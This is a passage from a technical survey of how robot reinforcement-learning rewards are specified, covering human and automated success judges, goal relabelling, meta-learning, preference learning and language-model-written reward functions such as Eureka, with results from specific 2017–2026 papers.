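MT-Opt learned without human demonstrations. Simple scripts generated its first attempts, grasping an object about 10% of the time and placing one on the plate 47% of the time. Many recent projects instead train a policy to imitate human demonstrations and then refine it by reinforcement learning. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 used different methods to judge the refined policies.

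The robotics company Physical Intelligence relied on people. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, refined a vision-language-action model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. For espresso, success meant completing every step within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee. All the tasks used the same reward:

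- −1 at every step before the end
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large negative number at the end of a failed one

This reward favours finishing quickly, but it contains no information about shirts or cups and does not measure progress. To measure progress, the researchers trained a value network to predict the return from camera images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps remaining. If the network predicts that 400 steps remain and, 50 steps later, that 300 remain, the robot has come 100 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so its actions score −50 − 300 + 400 = +50. If it instead drops the shirt and the predicted number of remaining steps rises to 600, its actions score −50 − 600 + 400 = −250. The policy learns from both kinds of action, with the better ones labelled "positive", and the researchers then run it with the label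 set to "positive".

The value network serves a similar purpose to the potentials in the section on theory, but it learns from labelled attempts which states are closer to success. For box assembly, two rounds of practice required 1,920 labelled attempts, 720 of them with human corrections. On espresso and varied laundry, the model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour after practice and failed about half as often. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system still depends on people for labels, corrections and resets.

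Changing the labels could also change the task. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy met this requirement 97% of the time, without anyone writing a formula for the collar's position.

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) refined policies for eight tasks, including pouring, folding a towel and loading an orange juicer. On seven of them, an operator gave the robot a reward of 1 by pressing a key when it succeeded. Success averaged 68% after imitation and reached 100% in every evaluation after refinement. The robots practised for about 85 hours over 7,000 attempts. Pressing the key also ended the attempt, so somebody had to watch the robot constantly on those seven tasks.

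Programs can do some of this watching. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) refined policies for sorting LEGO bricks, putting earbuds into a charging case and moving a cable from one router to another. Their system, PARTS, practises only the steps where the starting policy often fails. For each such step, a person wrote a "contract" that included a definition of success. Coding agents (language models that write and revise programs) then turned it into a program that judged the attempts. For grasping a brick, success meant lifting it at least 5 cm and holding it for at least one second, with confirmation from the wrist camera.

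People reviewed the programs' decisions on labelled attempts, and the agents revised the code in response. The programs then supplied every reward for the bricks and the cable, but a person still had to check the labels for the earbuds because the vision-language model had trouble telling an earbud in its slot from one resting on top of the case.

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a general vision-language model as the judge. After each attempt, the model received the instruction and two images, taken before and after the attempt, and returned success or failure. The system, FIND, practised eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as putting a cube into a bowl and taking it out, so the end of one task could be the start of another. It mostly chose tasks the robot had recently done badly. One six-hour run included 456 attempts and no human labels, although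 people had to rearrange the objects 30 times.

Across five runs, the success rate as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. The model's judgements gave a final rate of 70.4%. If the policy had learned to exploit the model's judgements, the model's figure should have been well above the human one. This comparison still required people to judge 800 attempts at each evaluation (20 for each of eight tasks in each of five runs).

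Other automatic judges have been less reliable. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports that one detector could replace the operator's key on three physical tasks, but a general visual reward model confused near-successes with successes. A later section covers such models.

| System | Who or what judged success | Tasks refined | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| π∗0.6 | People | Laundry, espresso and boxes, with several kinds of laundry task | None |
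| RL-100 | A person with a key, except on one task | 8 | On one task |
| PARTS | Programs, with human checks for earbuds | 3 | None |
| FIND | A vision-language model | 8 | None |

### How far a binary signal goes

These results suggest that if a policy already succeeds fairly often, a simple judgement of success or failure may be enough to improve it, which would weaken the claim that reward design limits robot learning. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning then only has to refine actions, not discover them, which relaxes "reward-shaping demands". A policy that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to get its first reward, compared with about a million in the earlier example of 20 random choices.

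A robot rewarded only for completing a whole task may rarely earn a reward. Suppose a task has three steps, which a policy completes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The whole task succeeds in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 14% of attempts. In most failures, the robot completes at least one step but gets no reward for it. If each step has its own binary reward, the robot earns a reward in 40% of its attempts at even the hardest steps.

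Su and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on physical robots. On the cable task, the starting policy succeeded in 50% of 20 attempts. After 29 minutes of practice, three existing methods that received a reward only at the end of the task reached 20%, 65% and 70%. PARTS, with a reward for the insertion step, reached 95% after the same amount of practice. The methods also differed in their learning algorithms, and the researchers left out the human corrections that one existing method normally uses, so the reward may explain only part of the difference.

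This approach can keep rewards binary, but it needs more of them. The three tasks had five difficult steps between them, and each step needed its own definition of success. Su and colleagues suggest dense rewards for individual steps as a future improvement for cases where success is rare.

One of the eight tasks in RL-100 had a hand-written dense reward. The robot had to push a T-shaped block into a target position, and the reward at each step was

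(exp(−3e) − 1) + (−1 if the block barely moved) − 5 · (change in action)²

where e is the error in the block's position and orientation. The first term is 0 when the block is exactly in place and about −0.78 at an error of 0.5. Lei and colleagues say they used this reward because the task requires continuous, precise control. A weak starting policy can't have been the reason, since imitation alone reached 64% on this task but only 48% on pouring and on box folding, which both used the key. They don't report trying the key alone on the block, so we don't know whether the dense reward was necessary. Even on the other tasks, they added small penalties for taking too long and for jerky movement.

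A binary label also treats a clumsy success the same as a smooth one. *CLIFT* (2026), which refines policies for humanoid robots, uses a dense reward model to score progress, quality of movement and safety. It used human preferences on 100 pairs of attempts to choose among rewards proposed by a vision-language model.

Binary rewards may not be enough when a model has no demonstrations to learn from. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) describes training a vision-language-action model in simulation to control a robot for which it had no demonstrations. The researchers found that they needed a dense reward, and they note that methods with binary rewards had worked when the model had at least a small amount of demonstration data. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* proposes a dense reward even for a competent policy. That reward is based on how closely a predicted state matches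 an image of the goal.

Demonstrations take work too, and that work also grows with the number of tasks. Fang and colleagues used 50 for each of their eight tasks. Lei and colleagues collected 804 in 12.5 hours, and Su and colleagues used between 100 and 500 per task, many from a public dataset. MT-Opt needed no demonstrations for its twelve tasks, but its robots made nearly 800,000 attempts, over a hundred times as many as in RL-100. Starting from demonstrations saves much robot time and often removes the need for shaping, but it takes hours of human teleoperation.

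### Missing comparisons and missing hours

None of these teams trained the same robot on the same tasks twice, once with hand-written rewards and once with their own judge. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much work the judges saved, or whether better rewards would have let the teams attempt more tasks.

The teams also chose tasks that suited their judges. MT-Opt's tasks left visible results, and FIND's were reversible and within the starting policy's abilities. Success rates on such tasks give little idea of how well the same judges would do on a random sample of household chores. The later projects had few tasks, but this doesn't show that rewards limited the number, because many of those tasks were longer and harder than MT-Opt's, and each also needed demonstrations and robot time.

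Most of the reports give robot time in much more detail than human time. Kalashnikov and colleagues estimate that their seven robots could make 23,000 attempts a day. At that rate, 800,000 attempts would take about five weeks, but the collection took 16 months, and they don't say how much of the difference came from work on the detector. Amin and colleagues count attempts but not the hours people spent labelling them. In PARTS, 17 minutes of practice raised the share of LEGO bricks sorted from 54% to 82%, but Su and colleagues don't say how long it took to identify the difficult step, write its contract and review the programs. If that work took an afternoon, specifying the task took more than ten times as long as practising it.

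## Experiments that share one reward rule across tasks

In the physical projects above, almost every new task needed its own definition of success. Some researchers have looked for a single rule that supplies rewards for many tasks. The simplest is "bring the object to the goal position", which covers every position a user might choose. Other methods let a robot invent tasks to practise on, prepare a policy for rewards nobody has written yet, or work out a new task's reward from those of related tasks. These methods can greatly reduce the work of specifying training tasks, but somebody still has to tell the robot which task to do, often by supplying a reward.

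### Reaching any goal with one formula

In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, the policy receives a description of the goal as an extra input, and one formula computes the reward for every goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 0 when an object was within a small distance of the goal position and −1 otherwise. An attempt that pushes a box to the wrong place therefore receives −1 at every step.

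*Hindsight relabelling* uses such failures. After each attempt, the algorithm stores a second copy of the recording, in which it replaces the goal with a position the box reached and recomputes the rewards. For example, if the goal is 30 cm away, the tolerance is 2 cm, and the robot moves the box only 12 cm in three steps, the second copy can use the box's final position as the goal, so that the attempt counts as a success.

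| Step | Movement of the box | Reward with the original goal (30 cm) | Reward with the new goal (12 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 to 9 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 to 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

The relabelled recording is a valid example of how to move a box 12 cm, because the goal affects the robot's choice of actions but not how the box responds to them. The learning algorithm only has to be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that a different policy chose, or that the same policy chose for a different goal. *GCHR* (2025) explains that the new goal can be the last position in the attempt or any position reached after the action being relabelled. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), this creates a curriculum without anyone designing one, because the first relabelled goals are ones a random policy can reach, and they move closer to the real goals as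 the policy improves. MT-Opt rescored old attempts in a similar way, but for twelve fixed tasks.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row, and the row has to match a target. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for rows of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved rows of 50, which have about 10¹⁵ possible settings. They then trained the simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a target position. The algorithm they used for the arm learned all three tasks with relabelling and none without it. Relabelling also worked better with the sparse reward than with the shaped rewards they tried, so at least for these tasks nobody needed to design a dense reward.

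The goals still needed some design. At first, the researchers could not train a policy for picking up the box unless half the attempts began with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some goals were on the table and others in the air. Relabelling also helps little if the robot never touches the box, because the only position the box "reaches" is its starting one. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance, and that relabelling does not remove this problem.

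In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Wang, Javali and colleagues trained very deep networks to reach goals in simulation without demonstrations or task-specific rewards. Their performance on walking and manipulation tasks was 2 to 50 times that of the shallow networks usually used in this field.

A goal state describes only how an attempt should end. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of tasks that need more than this, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a dangerous region or reaching it in a particular way. A physical robot also needs a way to detect whether the goal has been reached. One object tracker may be enough to check a hundred box positions, but it will not detect whether a towel is folded.

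### Why meta-learning needs rewards twice

A meta-learning policy usually has to infer its task from the rewards it receives, so people must supply rewards for each new task as well as for the training tasks. For example, a table with a button and a drawer looks the same whether the task is to press the button or open the drawer. If the reward is sparse and the robot does neither, the rewards it receives don't distinguish the two tasks.

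Gupta and colleagues wrote that meta-learning "shifts the human burden from algorithm to task design". That burden is much heavier during training than afterwards. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (2021), Pong, Nair and colleagues note that a trained policy may adapt after only a handful of attempts, which a person could reasonably score by hand, but that meta-training often takes even more attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning.

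A robot could in principle avoid most of this scoring by training on recordings that people have scored once. Pong and colleagues found that a policy trained this way learns to recognise tasks from the recorded attempts, but on a new task it has to rely on its own exploration, which may look quite different. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to work out which direction of movement earned rewards. After training on recordings, it could move in many directions when it adapted to recorded data, but only up and to the left when it adapted to its own exploration.

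The solution was to let the robot practise without rewards and have a network estimate them. The network first learns to predict the rewards in the recordings, given a summary of the task. During practice, the algorithm picks one of the recorded tasks, and the network estimates the reward each new step would have earned in that task. The policy can then train on its own exploration without anybody scoring it.

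The researchers tested this method, SMAC, in six simulated settings. In the hardest, a robot arm had to press buttons, open drawers or lift objects, and it received a reward only for success. The recordings covered 50 training tasks with 50 attempts each. A scripted policy made these attempts, often while doing a different task from the rewarded one, so only 46% of them succeeded. In all six settings, SMAC performed nearly as well on new tasks as a policy that had received the true rewards throughout its practice.

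SMAC removed the need for rewards during practice, but somebody still had to supply them for the recordings, including 2,500 attempts in the arm setting, and for a few attempts at each new task. The new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, with different arrangements of objects, so the experiment provides little evidence about how SMAC would perform on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

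### Tasks that the robot generates for itself

Gupta and colleagues tried to eliminate the training rewards. They used an existing method, DIAYN, in which a policy receives a random code number and a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to predict the code from the states the robot visits. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct code. With ten codes, a robot that behaves the same way for all of them receives about ln 0.1 = −2.3 a step, while one whose behaviour identifies the code with 90% certainty receives ln 0.9 = −0.1. The policy therefore learns a different behaviour for each code, such as running left for one and right for another. MAML, the meta-learning algorithm from the benchmark experiments, then trains on the ten reward functions that the trained discriminator defines.

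The researchers justified this with a worst-case argument. Suppose an attempt can end in any of 1,000 states, a user wants one particular state, and the robot doesn't keep track of the states it has already tried. If it is equally likely to end in any of them, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to find the right one. Any other way of exploring would take longer for at least one of the states, so practising on all of them equally gives the best guarantee when nothing is known about the user's wishes. (The proof assumes that actions have predictable results.)

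By the same calculation, if users only ever want ten of the 1,000 states, a robot that explored just those ten would need ten attempts on average instead of 1,000. Knowing which tasks people want is therefore valuable, but a robot cannot learn this by experimenting on its own.

Gupta and colleagues tested self-generated tasks in simulation with a point moving on a plane, a two-legged "cheetah" that had to run at a given speed, and a four-legged "ant" that had to walk to a given place. In all three, a policy that had practised on generated tasks learned the test tasks faster than one trained from scratch. For the point and the cheetah, it soon caught up with a policy that had trained on hand-designed tasks. For the ant, the hand-designed tasks worked better. Badly chosen hand-designed tasks often worked less well than the generated ones. Even a discriminator with random weights produced helpful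 practice tasks for the point and the ant, which suggests that part of the benefit came from learning how the robot moves.

*Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes CARML, a method that generates tasks from camera images. CARML groups recorded attempts that look similar and turns each group into a task. The reward is higher for images typical of the chosen group and for images that are rare overall, so the robot both practises a behaviour and explores. CARML then regroups all the recordings, including the new ones, and repeats.

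In a simulated room with five objects, the CARML policy had to find out which object earned a reward and go to it. After four attempts, or 200 steps, it succeeded up to 71% of the time when the room stayed the same and 59% when the objects and their positions varied. A policy trained from scratch needed over a hundred times as many rewarded steps to do as well on a single object.

The failures show some effects of the difference between invented and real tasks. The policy sometimes stopped just short of the correct object to keep collecting the test reward, which depended on the distance to the object. CARML also transferred less well to a simulated arm that had to push an object to a goal. Jabri and colleagues suggest that the behaviours easiest to distinguish in images may have little to do with what people care about. They expect invented tasks always to differ somewhat from wanted ones,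 and to differ more in more complex environments.

### Building tasks from predicates

A designer can narrow this gap by specifying the general form of the tasks. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind did so in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. They built goals from *predicates*, statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "the purple ball is near the yellow pyramid". A policy earns a reward at each step in which its goal is true. Designers can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", so a small grammar produces a very large number of reward functions.

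Suppose there are 20 objects and one program that checks whether two of them are near each other. The designer can use that program to reward 190 goals, one for each pair of objects. Requiring two of these goals at once adds 190 × 189 / 2 = 17,955 more, for a total of 18,145 rewards from one program, though some of the combined goals may be physically impossible.

The final XLand policies trained on about 3.4 million different tasks. They earned rewards in every test level that people could solve, and did well at games they had not trained on, such as hide and seek. XLand-MiniGrid, a much faster version on a two-dimensional grid, includes ready-made collections of up to three million tasks for meta-learning. It also has rules that change objects, so putting two particular objects next to each other may turn them into a third. The policy has to discover both the rules and the goal by trial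 and error.

The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of the work needed to specify them. Three million tasks made from a few predicates may take less effort to specify than Meta-World's fifty. But a grammar can only express combinations of the relations its designer included. "Near" and "holding" can't be used to describe a neatly folded shirt, so that task would need a new predicate. On a physical robot, each predicate would also need something like a success detector. A good detector for "near" could be useful for thousands of tasks, but nobody has yet shown this for household chores.

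### Policies prepared for any reward

Another approach is to train a policy before anyone has chosen a reward, so that it can later use any reward without further training. This relies on the fact that a policy's return is the sum, over all states, of how often the robot visits each state times the reward there. The visits depend on the policy and the robot's physics, but not on the reward. Suppose a household robot has two policies with these expected numbers of visits to three places.

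| Policy | Door | Sink | Table | Return if only the table earns 1 | Return if the door earns 2 and the sink 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Once the visits are known, choosing the better policy for a new reward takes only multiplication and addition. A real robot has far too many states and possible policies for such a table. *Forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), compress it into two networks, F and B. Each returns a list of numbers, and the product

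F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

approximates how often the robot will visit state s′ after taking action a in state s and then following policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Here z is itself a list of numbers that identifies one of a large family of policies. To use a new reward r, the algorithm computes

z = average of r(s) · B(s) over recorded states

and runs the policy with that z. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier found that this reached about 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated tasks, provided that the training data covered the environment well.

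The formula for z contains r, so the user still has to state a reward. If the average runs over 10,000 recorded states, someone must supply 10,000 reward values, either with a program or by judging each state. Like the theorems on reward-free exploration, the method reduces the learning needed for each extra reward but doesn't supply the reward. The compression also loses detail. If B gives nearly the same numbers for a cup on the edge of a shelf and a cup just beyond it, the policy cannot respond properly to a reward that depends on the difference. The 2026 method that failed on Meta-World's ML45 test tasks also built on zero-shot reinforcement learning.

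In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) prepared policies for a narrower range of rewards. Their method, RCRL, assumes that the designer has already written the terms of a reward and may want to change their weights. The algorithm stores the value of each term separately. If a robot scores 0.8 for progress and 0.5 for effort at one step, the reward is 0.7 with weights of 1 and −0.2, and 0.4 with weights of 1 and −0.8. During training, the algorithm recalculates about half of the rewards with other weights and gives those weights to the policy as an input. The robot always acts according to the original weights during training, so the recalculated rewards require no extra attempts.

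A user could change a simulated cheetah's running speed, the height at which a one-legged robot stood, and how much effort a humanoid used, without retraining. The results were comparable to those of a policy trained under all of these rewards. The trial and error described in the section on surveys could therefore require much less training, because a designer could try several weights on one trained policy instead of training a new policy for each.

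Switching to a different task was harder. Nauman and colleagues trained humanoid policies on one of eight tasks while computing the rewards of the other seven from the same experience. With no further practice, policies for the best pairs of tasks reached up to 40% of the best possible performance on the second task. With 250,000 further steps, they reached up to 90%, but policies for other pairs did much worse. If a policy never attempts a movement, it has no data for learning that movement's value under another reward. The rewards for all eight tasks also existed in advance, so the user chose from a list rather than describing anything new.

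### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

People can also convey a reward by demonstrating a task instead of writing the reward down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be nearly optimal. If every task needs its own demonstrations, the work still grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this work by assuming that related tasks have similar rewards. Their algorithm penalises each task's reward for differing from the average over all tasks, so a new task needs only a few demonstrations to show how its reward differs from that average.

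The experiment used a 9 × 9 grid with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. The three tasks had the same rewards for the first three materials but different rewards for gold and silver. With 1,000 demonstrations of each of the other two tasks, the algorithm needed only one or two demonstrations of the target task. With none, it failed on two of the three tasks. An algorithm trained only on the target task needed at least 50 demonstrations.

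The method did not carry over to simulated robots. Gleave and Habryka combined a more scalable form of inverse reinforcement learning with meta-learning, but the underlying algorithm did badly even on single tasks with plenty of demonstrations. They think this was because the tasks could be solved in several quite different ways.

*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) had more success by learning only part of the reward. It divides the reward into a task-specific part and a "common-sense" part that encourages behavior wanted in every task, such as handling fragile objects gently or not wasting electricity. The algorithm receives the task-specific part and infers the common-sense part from demonstrations.

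In the Meta-World experiments, the common-sense rule was that the gripper should move at a certain speed. When the algorithm learned from a single task, the policy it trained moved at the right speed, but the reward it inferred had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. A new policy trained on that reward did not learn the right speed, even on the same task. When the algorithm learned from demonstrations of several different tasks, the correlation was 0.88. A new policy trained with that reward on a task outside the training set moved at an average speed of 0.69, where the target was 0.8. A policy trained without the learned reward moved at 0.32. A reward learned from several versions of one task worked for new versions of that task but poorly for other tasks.

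This is some of the clearest evidence that training on many tasks can improve a reward as well as a policy. A designer with 100 tasks might have to specify safe and careful behaviour only once. But the rule in this experiment was much simpler than "handle fragile objects gently", and each task contributed thousands of demonstrations. The method also needs a separate reward for every task. Glazer and colleagues consider this easy because, they argue, computer vision can check whether a chore is finished, but the robot projects in the previous section suggest that it can take a lot of work.

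### Learning a new reward from a few comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, measured how many human judgements related tasks can save. In *preference learning*, a person watches two short clips of a robot and chooses the better one. A reward model gives a number to each step, and R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips. The model predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

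exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the person chooses the first. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions agree with the person's choices, and the robot learns from the resulting reward. This reward is dense even though the person answers only "first" or "second".

An untrained reward model needs thousands of answers for a single task. Hejna and Sadigh used MAML to find better starting weights by training the model on ten Meta-World tasks. They then tested it on six new ones, using a program that answered according to each task's true reward. The table compares the number of answers their method used with the number used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that starts from an untrained model.

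| New task | Answers with a pre-trained reward model | Answers with PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Close a window; close a door | 200 each | 4,000 each |
| Unlock a door; press a button | 500 each | 10,000 each |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The pre-trained model did about as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the answers, and most of the policies succeeded nearly every time. Over the six tasks, it needed 93,100 fewer answers than PEBBLE.

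The pre-training used 1.5 million comparisons (10 tasks, 25 variations of each, and 6,000 comparisons per variation). A program generated them from Meta-World's hand-written rewards, so they took no human time. If people had supplied them, the method would have saved work overall only after about 97 new tasks, because it saved an average of roughly 15,500 comparisons per task. Fewer pre-training comparisons might have been enough, since the researchers did not look for the minimum. Either way, the saving on later tasks depended on someone having specified rewards for the first ten.

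They also tried the method with real people. One expert user gave 64 answers to train policies to close a window and 100 to train policies to close a door. The sessions took about 45 minutes and an hour, respectively, including the wait for four policies to train in parallel. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE failed completely at the window task. People often could not answer the questions that the algorithm ranked as most informative, because the two clips looked almost identical, so the researchers let users skip questions and added more randomly chosen ones. In a test with four users on a simpler reaching task, performance began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

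Preferences can express some tasks that goal states cannot. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second, and the researchers compared learning from 200 preference answers with learning from 200 examples of successful states. When the examples came from random movement, with only the speed changed to the right value, the example-based method failed because the joint positions were not those of a running cheetah. It did better with examples from an expert policy, which someone who needs the robot to learn to run is unlikely to have, but still fell short of the preference method.

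A reward model can also carry over the wrong assumptions from earlier tasks. One model had learned from other tasks that the gripper should approach objects carefully, so it led the robot to grasp the door's handle before closing the door, although slamming the arm into the door would have been enough. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from an untrained model would be better for a very unfamiliar task.

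### Evidence from physical robots

Around 2021, Ibarz and colleagues judged that methods for generating tasks automatically had not yet achieved significant success in the real world. Most of the later experiments above, including those by Pong, Glazer, Nauman and their colleagues, took place only in simulation.

Some policies trained with shared reward rules have run on physical robots. In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues transferred a goal-reaching policy from simulation to a real arm. Hejna and Sadigh did the same with rewards learned from preferences, for reaching and for pushing a block. Their robot ended closer to the goal than one trained with PEBBLE in all four tests, but its average error always exceeded the researchers' threshold for success. The error was about 6 cm in both reaching tests, where the threshold was 2.5 cm, and 6 and 19 cm in the pushing tests, where it was 5 cm.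 The block carried printed markers so that cameras could track it.

The largest change has come from forward-backward representations. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), Li, Luo and colleagues trained a single policy in simulation and ran it on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. Without retraining, the robot could imitate a recorded movement, move into a target pose or follow a newly written reward. Recordings of human movement guided the policy during training towards behaviour that people might want. This partly addresses the objection that a robot left to itself will practise irrelevant tasks, but only by adding human data.

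The rewards in that project mostly concern the robot's own body, such as how fast it walks or how high it holds its hands. A humanoid can estimate all of these quantities with one set of built-in sensors. A reward for clearing a table depends on objects that the robot must first find and recognise, so the same approach would need to measure much more of the world.

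## Experiments in which language models write the rewards

Language models can write reward functions, which are usually short programs. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model drafts a reward from a task description, receives a report on the policy trained with it, and revises the draft. These systems automate the trial and error that most human designers rely on. In simulation, their rewards often work better than expert-written ones. But the process can involve training dozens of policies for a single task, and it requires some way to tell good policies from bad ones.

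### The loop in Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, described a loop that most later systems have kept:

1. The language model, GPT-4, reads a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the program can measure, such as an object's position or a joint's speed.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each one reports its terms separately as well as their total.
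3. The system trains a policy on each candidate.
4. A *fitness function*, which comes with the benchmark, scores each policy. For many of the tasks it is simply the success rate. The system keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest.
5. GPT-4 reads the winning reward and a summary of how its terms and the fitness score changed during training. It writes 16 revised candidates, and the loop returns to step 3.

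Each search lasted five rounds. The researchers ran five separate searches for each task, which comes to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 policy trainings.

The summary in step 5 is useful because a fitness score doesn't show which term caused a failure. When the summary left out the values of the separate terms, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one published example, the first draft of a reward for turning an object in a robot hand added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so the reward was higher when the fingertips were farther away. Two of the graduate students in the cabinet experiment made the same kind of mistake. The revised version corrected the draft's error without a person having to find it. It replaced the distance d with exp(−10d), which is 1 at contact and 0.37 at 10 cm, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

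Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did at least as well as the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 24 of them (83%), with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The benchmarks' developers had tuned the learning settings to suit the expert rewards. But Eureka could try 400 rewards per task and choose among them with the same fitness function that decided the final comparison, and the expert rewards had no such search behind them. The result shows that a long automated search can beat a finished human reward, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 designs rewards better than people do.

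Ma and colleagues also started the search from an expert's reward instead of GPT-4's first draft. On every task they tried, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka produced on its own. They suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The recorded design sessions with Hungry Thirsty are consistent with this, since most participants understood the task but misjudged how the reward values they chose would add up.

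### Writing the success test as well

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a person's comments instead of a fitness function. GPT-4 writes one reward, a policy trains on it, and a user watches videos of the result and describes what went wrong in ordinary language. This feedback requires someone to watch videos for each new task. Even without comments, the rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks from the Meta-World and ManiSkill2 benchmarks. On a cube-stacking task where the first reward failed completely, two rounds of comments raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, using only what an ordinary user would see.

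Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the tests for success and failure along with the reward. Their system, ARCHIE, doesn't search at all. It writes one reward and adds a large bonus for success:

bonus = 10 · T · max(B, 1)

where T is the maximum number of steps in an attempt and B is the sum of the reward's positive terms at the moment of success. Suppose T is 1,000 and B is 2. The bonus is then 20,000, while the positive terms can add up to at most 2,000 over the whole attempt, as long as they are never larger than at the end. A robot therefore gains nothing by waiting next to the object to collect small rewards.

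Agents trained with ARCHIE's rewards had high success rates on most of ten simulated tasks, including insertion and two-armed tasks. The hand-written rewards used only distances, and agents trained with them solved few of the tasks, so these rewards were probably a weaker baseline than expert-tuned ones.

The bonus also makes the success test more important. If the test accepts a peg resting beside its hole, the robot earns 20,000 for leaving it there. In ARCHIE, GPT-4 programs the test, but the user has to describe the conditions for success and failure, with details of the geometry, because the simulator's code rarely makes these clear.

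### Choosing among the candidates

Writing several rewards helps only if the system can tell which one is best. Suppose a fifth of a model's candidate rewards would train a successful policy. The chance that at least one of eight candidates works is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. But a system that cannot judge the resulting policies has to pick one at random, so its chance of success is still 20%. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that the average candidate fails, so a user needs several runs to find a good one.

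*Supervised* methods, such as Eureka, evaluate candidate rewards using the benchmark's score, while *unsupervised* methods never use it. For example, Cardenoso and Caarls had language models derive performance measures from the task description.

A supervised method still needs someone to define success, because its score is that definition. For opening a drawer, someone has already decided how far the drawer must move and written code to measure it. The method automates turning that measure into a reward an algorithm can learn from, which can be difficult, as the Meta-World developers found when they rewrote fifty rewards. But a robotics company with a new task would still have to write the success test before it could start the search.

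*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model in place of the benchmark's score. Its system, RDA, divides an instruction into steps, and the model rates each step from images of the robot's attempts and describes what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal. The policy soon passed the benchmark's test every time, but it pushed the package with its torso. RDA changed the reward so that moving the package earned nothing unless both hands were touching it. Over the search, another model's rating of how well the behaviour matched the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1. Eureka scored 0.28 on the same task, and some of its policies threw the package.

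On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka had similar success rates (90% and 87%), and the benchmark's dense rewards reached 74%. No person rated the behaviour in these experiments. The judges in the search and the evaluation were both OpenAI models, so they may make some of the same errors.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

Each of these papers used its own tasks, language model and learning algorithm, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, provides a common test called BIRD, which expresses 14 published methods as settings of one program. The researchers ran six of these methods on 21 simulated tasks: ten from Meta-World, five standard control tasks (Gym MuJoCo), four in which a robot assists a person (Assistax) and two in which a humanoid walks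 or crawls (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

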